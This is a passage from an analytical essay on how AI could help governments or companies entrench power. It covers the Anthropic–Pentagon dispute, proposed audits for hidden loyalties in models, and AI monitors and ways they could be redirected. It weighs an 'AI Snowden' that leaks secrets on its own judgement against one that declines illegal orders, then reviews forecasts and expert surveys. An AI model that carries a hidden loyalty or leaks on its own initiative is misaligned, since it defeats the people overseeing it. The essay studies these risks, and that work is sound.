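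Anthropic could make a restriction harder to ignore by training its model to refuse prohibited requests. But the D.C. Circuit treated that kind of training as grounds for exclusion. If the ruling stands, a Pentagon supplier that wants limits on how its model is used can either put them in writing, without being able to enforce them, or train them into the model and give the government a reason to ban it.

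Even if Anthropic won completely in court, a competitor could still do the work. The California judge accepted that the department may choose any supplier it likes, and Hegseth had said that many others had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

Even so, the refusal forced officials to publicly defend their demand for every lawful use, and it produced a court record about how a secretive part of government uses AI. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic, filed by employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google in their personal capacities. If enough skilled staff refused to work on mass surveillance, the government would find it harder to replace one supplier with another.

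However, Anthropic told the California court that the measures imposed after its refusal could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company might have given in, and a larger one might put its shareholders first. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company and giving more weight to the needs of a military at war. A government planning to abuse its powers may well be able to cite an emergency too.

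Relying on a company also raises a legitimacy problem. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and they could change their policy next year. The ban on surveillance protected Americans but not foreigners, and the public had no say in that choice. AFPI's argument is therefore reasonable but incomplete. Elected officials should decide how the military uses its tools, but a legislature must write the rules that bind those officials, and courts must be able to enforce them. The dispute arose because Congress had not written such a rule.

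### Proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want outside experts to audit powerful AI systems for hidden loyalties that could enable a coup. Auditors would need access to the model, its training data and records of who changed it. An audit could uncover an executive's secret instructions, but it would not stop a president who openly orders officials to use a system against opponents. An audit's value also depends on what happens to the findings. SlimmeCheck's auditors succeeded because Amsterdam was willing to drop the system. Auditors of the Flock network can do little with a log that gives only a vague reason for each search.

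Davidson and colleagues also want developers to share powerful systems with several parts of government, not just the executive. A court could then use AI to find an illegal contract in 100,000 pages of procurement documents. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, makes a similar case, speaking only for himself, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, July 2026). He warns that legislatures and courts are adopting AI much more slowly than the executive. He suggests giving AI monitors far more access to classified files than any human inspector gets, since an operator can erase a monitor's memory afterwards. Someone would still have to choose the monitor's instructions and act on its reports, so better software would not help much if the president's party controlled the legislature and did not want to investigate.

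Another proposal is a law requiring military and police AI systems to obey the constitution above any individual, keep records of important orders, and refuse clearly illegal ones. Barak doubts that a model's good character can prevent a power grab, partly because the model would have little information about the wider situation and commanders may not accept its refusals. Davidson and colleagues warn of the same problems. Barak also thinks it undemocratic for a company to design an "AI Snowden" that leaks secrets when it disapproves of what it sees.

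His objection is strong against an AI that takes dramatic action on its own judgement, but weaker against one that declines, as an honest official would, to draw up a list of opposition voters for the police. A legislature could decide which orders a government AI system must refuse, which would answer the complaint that a private company had made that choice. A government could still get around such a rule by training a new model, but that would take more people and more time.

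Officials need protection too, because they are often the first to learn that a system has a new use. Nagawa argues that the laws protecting civil servants need updating. A government could limit searches of its employees' records, require a stated reason for each search, and let employees appeal to a body whose members the leader cannot dismiss. Whistleblowers would also need to be able to contact legislators through a channel their own department does not monitor. These protections would sometimes shelter lazy or corrupt officials, so they should control how managers use the data without making dismissal impossible.

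Buying AI from several independent suppliers makes it harder for the head of one company to secretly control every system, but it also makes suppliers a weaker check on the state. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 5 percent chance of delivering a system with a hidden loyalty. The chance that all three do is about one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one does is about 14 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single supplier. The protection therefore depends on no single system being able to do great damage alone.

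Suppose that each supplier has an independent 70 percent chance of refusing to help with mass surveillance. The chance that every supplier refuses is 70 percent if the government has one supplier, 34 percent if it has three and 17 percent if it has five. Competition makes a company easier to replace, which helps when the company is the threat but does harm when the company is the last obstacle to surveillance. Having several suppliers is still better, provided that the ban on surveillance is in a law that applies to all of them.

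### Restricting AI or spreading it

Some of these safeguards conflict with other efforts to make AI safe. Barak describes this as a choice between control and distribution. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies makes it harder for terrorists to use them to design a biological weapon. But it also gives a few people tools that nobody else can match, so journalists, courts and opposition parties have to investigate those people with weaker ones.

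Barak imagines how this could happen without anyone planning it. Job losses turn the public against AI, and opposition slows the construction of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Then a terrorist group uses AI in an attack that causes real but limited harm, and the US government panics and blocks the release of all new models. Only the companies that build the most powerful systems and the national security agencies continue to use them. In his story, this leads to a secret race with China that ends in the temptation to strike first. The same arrangement would suit an incumbent who wanted to use AI against opponents at home, because outsiders would know little about what the systems could do.

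The essay recommends restrictions that target specific, measurable dangers instead of broad ones based on hypothetical risks. Barak favours wide access to AI for cybersecurity because he expects it to help defenders more than attackers, as it can find and repair faults in software that small organisations have no staff to maintain. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he sees refusals as a way to gain time to improve vaccines, disease detection and the screening of DNA orders.

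Barak also argues that if a model is reliable enough for national security or for training its own successor, developers should be able to make it safe enough for the public. This does not quite follow, because a hundred vetted analysts are very unlikely to include someone who wants to start an epidemic, whereas a hundred million users may well include several. He acknowledges that restricted and public deployments face different attacks, but replies that restricted ones also hide failures that outsiders would notice. His employer sells access to AI and so has an interest in wide distribution, but that does not make his warning about concentrated power wrong.

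A temporary halt to AI development raises the same difficulty. It could give safety researchers time to catch up, but Barak points out that it might also preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did for the countries that had already tested weapons. Inspectors intrusive enough to verify a halt could also become a source of power. He still thinks a halt should remain an option, and notes that a recent AI Futures Project plan combines a slowdown with full transparency about research and wide access to AI.

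The conflict extends to privacy. A company that lets the public use powerful models has to watch for misuse, and the easiest way is to keep and examine users' conversations. Those records would be very valuable to a government looking for opponents. Barak proposes letting only AI monitors read the conversations, under strict rules about what they may report and how long the company keeps the data. This would protect users much better than human analysts would. But it would also create a system that reads the private questions of hundreds of millions of people, and a government could use it against critics by ordering the company to change what the monitors report.

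## How plausible the scenarios are

Most foresight authors describe elite rule under AI without saying how likely it is. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* to inform decisions under deep uncertainty rather than predict a single outcome. Uncertainty is deep when experts disagree about how events cause one another as well as about the odds. They accept that people will judge the scenarios' plausibility differently.

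Scenario writers have reasonable grounds for not giving probabilities. No country has yet automated its police and army, so nobody can count how often such countries became dictatorships. Officials who read that a scenario has a 4 percent chance may also dismiss it before considering how they would respond. In their 2014 review of this debate among scenario planners, Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin treat plausibility and probability as separate standards.

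Forecasters object that decisions depend on probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm by a tenth. It is worth the money only if that chance is above 1 percent, but "plausible" could mean 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 2. An author who gives no probability also can never be proved wrong, so readers cannot learn whose scenarios to trust.

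The two approaches can work together if scenario authors describe what might happen and forecasters then estimate the chance of specific events. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has tried something similar. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* plots foreign policy experts' estimates for 2035 on a grid of four possible worlds.

### Why detailed stories seem likelier than they are

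The Joint Research Centre's "Big Tech Power Grab" has five steps. If each had a 70 percent chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a chance of 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. A reader who finds every step fairly believable may therefore overestimate how likely the ending is. One unlikely step also greatly lowers the total. If the companies had only a 10 percent chance of gaining control through government debt, and the other four steps stayed at 70 percent, the total would fall to about 2 percent.

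Even professional forecasters make this mistake. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of them how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates because the invasion gave them a cause they could picture, even though a suspension that comes with an invasion cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason.

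An outcome can be fairly likely even when each detailed scenario leading to it is unlikely, because there may be several ways to reach it. Suppose a ruling party, an elected leader and the head of an AI company each have a separate five-step route to entrenched rule, with about a 17 percent chance of success. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 42 percent. If all three depend on the same first two steps, such as AI that can replace most workers and a state willing to use it, the chance falls to about 35 percent.

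These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the limits of an objection to one story. Someone who finds the debt purchase absurd has good reason to reject that version of company rule, but the companies might still gain leverage by threatening to withdraw services. A long list of routes to elite rule is not strong evidence either, because a writer who spends months inventing them may spend much less time on how each could fail.

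Some scenarios are also hard to break into steps. In a commentary on the US intelligence scenario "Renaissance of Democracies", the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2021) describes transparency as both a precondition for that future and a consequence of it. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would understate how likely the scenario is, because each makes the other easier.

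### Two scenarios that events can test

*COVID-19 Surveillance Strengthens Authoritarian Governments* (Clark, 2020) is a scenario for 2025 written for Foretell, a forecasting project at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, imagined that governments would pay for better surveillance to fight the pandemic, then use it to watch crowds and map people's social contacts. Democracies would respond by restricting surveillance, while authoritarian countries, above all China, would collect more data, attract the best companies and export ever cheaper systems.

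He gave no probability, so the table compares his description with events without scoring it as a forecast.

| What Clark described for 2025 | What happened | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Governments find other uses for pandemic systems | Officials in Henan used China's Health Code in 2022 to keep bank depositors from a protest | Well, though this is one case |
| Democracies restrict surveillance by law | The EU's bans took effect in February 2025, but the US Congress left agencies free to buy location data | Well for Europe, poorly for the United States |
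| Surveillance is less controversial in authoritarian countries | Anger at pandemic controls helped to cause China's White Paper protests | Poorly for China in 2022 |
| Authoritarian countries develop and sell most of the technology | Chinese companies exported widely, but German and Israeli companies also sold abroad | Uncertain, because lists of deals do not show market shares |

His larger claim was that cheap surveillance would be the greatest threat to democracy. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the world has lost the democratic gains made since 1978 and that most people live in autocracies. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) finds instead that democracy stabilised in 2025 after eight years of decline, with the United States as a glaring exception. According to Democracy Without Borders, the number of countries that EIU classes as hybrid or authoritarian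 fell from 90 to 87. EIU also describes authoritarian states as extremely stable, which fits Clark's title, but they could be stable for many reasons other than surveillance.

Clark also listed eight measures of whether the world was moving in this direction, including publications on computer vision, money raised by surveillance companies and American media coverage of facial recognition. Three were still marked "pending", including Chinese exports, and he was asking readers to suggest a measure of facial recognition in China. The measures track research, money, attention and use, so all eight could have risen without any government becoming harder to remove.

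*AI 2027* has a more systematic record. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had run at roughly two-thirds of the predicted pace. That is a respectable result for such a specific story, though the project was grading its own work. But the predictions mostly concerned AI capabilities, computing power and company finances, with little about political control. The committee that governs AI in the slowdown ending appears only later in the story, so the 2025 results provide little evidence about who will control AI.

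### What experts worry about

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, questioned 2,778 of them in 2023. One question was how much concern various scenarios deserved, including authoritarian rulers using AI to control their population. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports that 73 percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for authoritarian misuse, compared with 86 percent for misinformation and 71 percent for inequality.

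This is good evidence that the worry is common among people who build AI, but it does not show how likely they think the scenario is. A researcher could be extremely concerned about something with a 2 percent chance. Respondents may also have interpreted the scenario differently. China already uses AI to control its population, so someone could tick "extreme" without expecting any democracy to fall.

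AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, based on answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Respondents gave a mean chance of 18.3 percent, and a median of 10 percent, that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median had been 5 percent in 2023. These figures are poor estimates of the chance of elite rule, because an answer could refer to AI systems escaping all human control, and a respondent might not count a country where a few people still control the AI as a loss of human power.

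Forecasts in the same survey depended heavily on how the question was worded. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2098. The difference matters for the claim that rulers will stop needing workers and officials, which could come true within 16 years by the first answer but only after 70 by the second. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the well-documented biases of expert surveys.

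Who is surveyed can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, using a question adapted from the 2023 survey. The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among the researchers. People who attend such an event are probably more worried about AI risk than most. The AI Impacts sample underrepresents researchers at leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to and are therefore less likely to be invited.

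For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The two concerns raised most often were the concentration of power and AI progress speeding up out of public view. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were, so a survey with few company researchers may understate how fast people inside the industry expect AI to improve.

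*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, comes closest to giving a probability. When asked to choose the three AI risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030, 23.5 percent of the experts included "power centralization". Only weapons and cyberattacks scored higher, at 26.8 percent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent, so power centralisation stands out, although about three-quarters of the experts did not choose it.

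Experts also estimated how likely each risk in their own field was to cause a catastrophe. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they put the probability for power centralisation above 10 percent by 2030, even if governments and companies adopted cost-effective safeguards. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A monopoly that cost its customers more than $100 billion could therefore count even if it held no political power. Specialists in the concentration of power may also have chosen the subject because it worries them. The categories overlap, and GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) notes that the probabilities should not be added together.

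CFR surveyed 350 experts, whose main concerns were similar and included democratic backsliding and AI companies' influence over their regulators.

Other studies are more useful for ideas than for measurement. Pew Research Center's *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes* reports the views of 305 experts, not randomly sampled, whom Pew and Elon University asked for "the most harmful or menacing changes in digital life that are likely to occur" by 2035. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University feared that surveillance could become effective enough to leave some places "locked into particularly horrific status quos". Overall, 37 percent of the experts were more concerned than excited about the changes they expected, 18 percent were more excited than concerned, and 42 percent were equally both. Because the question asked for menacing changes, the number of experts who mentioned surveillance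 is weak evidence of how many expect it to succeed.

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2024) asked 328 experts a more neutral question in late 2023, about how AI will have changed life by 2040. It calls this canvassing "nonscientific" too. The philosopher Evan Selinger warned that AI could make it nearly impossible to enter a public space without being identified. The sociologist Karl van Meter thought AI was unlikely to change the structure of modern societies at all.

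### Forecasts of particular events

Forecasters have also put probabilities on narrower events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers its regular panel of AI experts gave in May and June 2026. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has a series called *Five Years After AGI* (2024), whose questions assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and does not wipe out humanity. The Metaculus figures below date from October and November 2025.

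| Question | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least four of the ten largest economies be authoritarian by 2040, if AI progress is rapid? | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | About 25% |
| Will at least five be? | The same experts | 5% |
| Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power? | 59 Metaculus forecasters | 6% |
| Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy? | Metaculus forecasters | 6% |
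| Will the US government take control of an American AI company or project before 2029? | Metaculus forecasters | 20% |
| What share of the world's people will live in a democracy in 2040? | 29 Metaculus forecasters | 52.5% |
| Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be? | 36 Metaculus forecasters | 13% |

The forecast about large economies is the most relevant. EIU now classes only two of the ten, China and Russia, as authoritarian, so a total of four would probably mean that two large democracies had become authoritarian. Experts expect the total to stay at about two when they make no assumption about AI. "Rapid" progress means AI that can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. If the chance of rapid progress were 20 percent, an invented figure, it would add about 5 percentage points to the overall chance of reaching four.

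The estimate is only a rough guide to the risk of entrenchment. A country could lose many of its freedoms and still fall into EIU's "hybrid" category, and one that became authoritarian might recover a few years later. The panel's median answer also doesn't show that the experts disagreed about causes. Those who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. Nobody has tested whether panels can forecast political change after a technology like AI.

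The 13 percent in the last row, from *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?* (will_aldred, 2024), would mean almost no change if the forecasters counted only people in liberal democracies, as a related Metaculus question does. Under that stricter definition, about 1.05 billion people lived in democracies in 2023, or 13 percent of the world's population. Readers could easily mistake the forecast for a prediction of collapse when they see it next to the 52.5 percent in Metaculus' *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy* (2021).

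The company forecasts have the opposite problem, because they concern very visible kinds of power. The 6 percent forecast in *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024) would not cover a company like Apex in Hadshar's story, which controls the advice that a government receives but has no army. The 20 percent chance of a government takeover is relevant to the scenarios that begin with a national AI project, but a government could take over one company and leave several competitors alone.

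Forecasts of authoritarian capture in the United States can depend heavily on how it is defined. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US*, a collection from October 2025, lists a 25 percent chance on Metaculus that the country would not be a democracy by 2030, but only a 3 percent chance that Donald Trump would be in power beyond 2028. Another Metaculus forecast put the country's score on the EIU Democracy Index in 2040 at about 7.1 out of 10, and EIU classes a country as authoritarian only at 4 or below. None of the three forecasts is specifically about AI.

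Judging by these numbers, informed people seem to take the spread of authoritarian rule seriously, especially if AI improves quickly, and to think open rule by a company is less likely. The Metaculus samples are small, and none of the forecasts covers rule that lasts for centuries. Caplan's 5 percent estimate for a totalitarian world government addresses that question, but it is one economist's guess.

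### Precise numbers from an unclear model

*Brace for Impact* (Gerlich, 2024) shows what can go wrong when researchers attach numbers to scenarios. Gerlich, of the Swiss Business School, took 30 senior specialists from organisations such as Microsoft, OpenAI and the World Bank through three Delphi rounds. They raised 1,947 factors in the first round. He then ran thousands of simulations to estimate how likely different developments were by 2040.

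Gerlich reports a 90 percent probability that automation will raise unemployment to between 40 and 50 percent, and the same probability that governments will be unable to manage the consequences. He puts the probability of unrest that might lead to conflict abroad at 65 percent, and the probability that AI will change faster than regulation at 100 percent. The study gives no probability for surveillance or elite rule. But people would lose much of their leverage as workers and taxpayers if unemployment rose that high, so it matters how well supported the unemployment estimate is.

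The simulation uses the Monte Carlo method, which draws random values for each variable from a range the researcher has chosen. If Gerlich had assumed that unemployment would probably lie between 40 and 50 percent, most of the simulated futures would show that result whether he ran a thousand of them or a million. He says the ranges came from expert judgement and historical data, but the paper does not print them, and supporting data are available only on request. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the 90 percent came from evidence and how much from the assumptions.

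The figures also reflect an implausible degree of confidence. A 90 percent chance of unemployment between 40 and 50 percent leaves only 10 percent for all other levels combined, including those seen in rich countries today. The final round aimed at consensus, which may have encouraged experts to drop their doubts. It is also unclear whether the 65 percent chance of unrest is conditional on mass unemployment. If it is, the chance of both is 0.9 × 0.65, or about 59 percent.

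The study is useful as a list of what 30 specialists thought could go wrong, but its percentages should carry very little weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures are also based on judgement, but each is for a defined event with a date, so others can eventually check them.

### Signs to watch for

People who distrust all these estimates can still decide in advance which events would change their minds. CFR's survey questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked experts how much their estimates would shift if various events happened within three years, including a government taking over a leading AI company, a binding international treaty and large protests against AI.

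An event is evidence for a scenario only if it is more likely when the scenario is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a person sees a 30 percent chance that AI can replace most of a country's police. An independent trial might be three times as likely to succeed if AI can do this as if it can't, so a success should raise the estimate to about 56 percent. A minister's announcement of a new AI system might be only 1.1 times as likely, since ministers make such announcements either way, so it should raise the estimate to only about 32 percent.

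| Claim in the scenario | What would make it more believable | What would make it less believable |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes monitoring cheap | Independent tests show that software can find unknown organisers with few false flags, and police need fewer informants | Police keep adding staff to check the software's mistakes |
| Monitoring weakens opposition | Protests stay rare for years after a national rollout, including in counts by foreign observers | Large protests recur in closely watched cities |
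| Rulers can control what people believe | AI persuasion lasts for months among people who distrust the government | People leave assistants that favour the government, or ignore their political answers |
| AI can replace officials and soldiers | A ministry works well after losing most of its staff, or an army deploys robots that need no human approval to use force | Agencies rehire people, and armies keep humans in charge of force |
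| The state needs its citizens less | Taxes on wages shrink as a share of revenue, and spending on schools and health falls too | Voters win higher taxes on AI profits and a lasting share of the income |
| The ruling group becomes hard to remove | A government with these tools survives a general strike and a split among its leaders | Leaders with these tools lose elections and leave, or their own allies remove them |

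Forecasts could provide some of the evidence for the last row. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* describes a measure of American democracy based on predictions that people can later check, whereas older indices depend more on expert opinion. A sudden fall in the measure after an event, such as an order to use federal data against protesters, would be more informative than its level on any one day.

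Country rankings may be less useful for judging plausibility. *AI Amplified Democratic Backsliding* describes a pilot that scored countries on how well they might withstand such backsliding, from 86.2 for Denmark to 28.6 for China. The top ten were all liberal democracies. The scores would help more if they could show which of two similar democracies was in greater danger.

Some signs will appear too late to be useful. By the time a government has survived a general strike by using automated police, its opponents may have few options left. Tests of police software, rules about who can command military AI and the sources of tax revenue would show a change earlier. Outsiders could see in a budget that a ministry had replaced its staff with AI, but they would need an audit to find the hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues warn about. If a government or company refused an audit, a lack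 of reported problems would be very weak evidence that its systems were safe.
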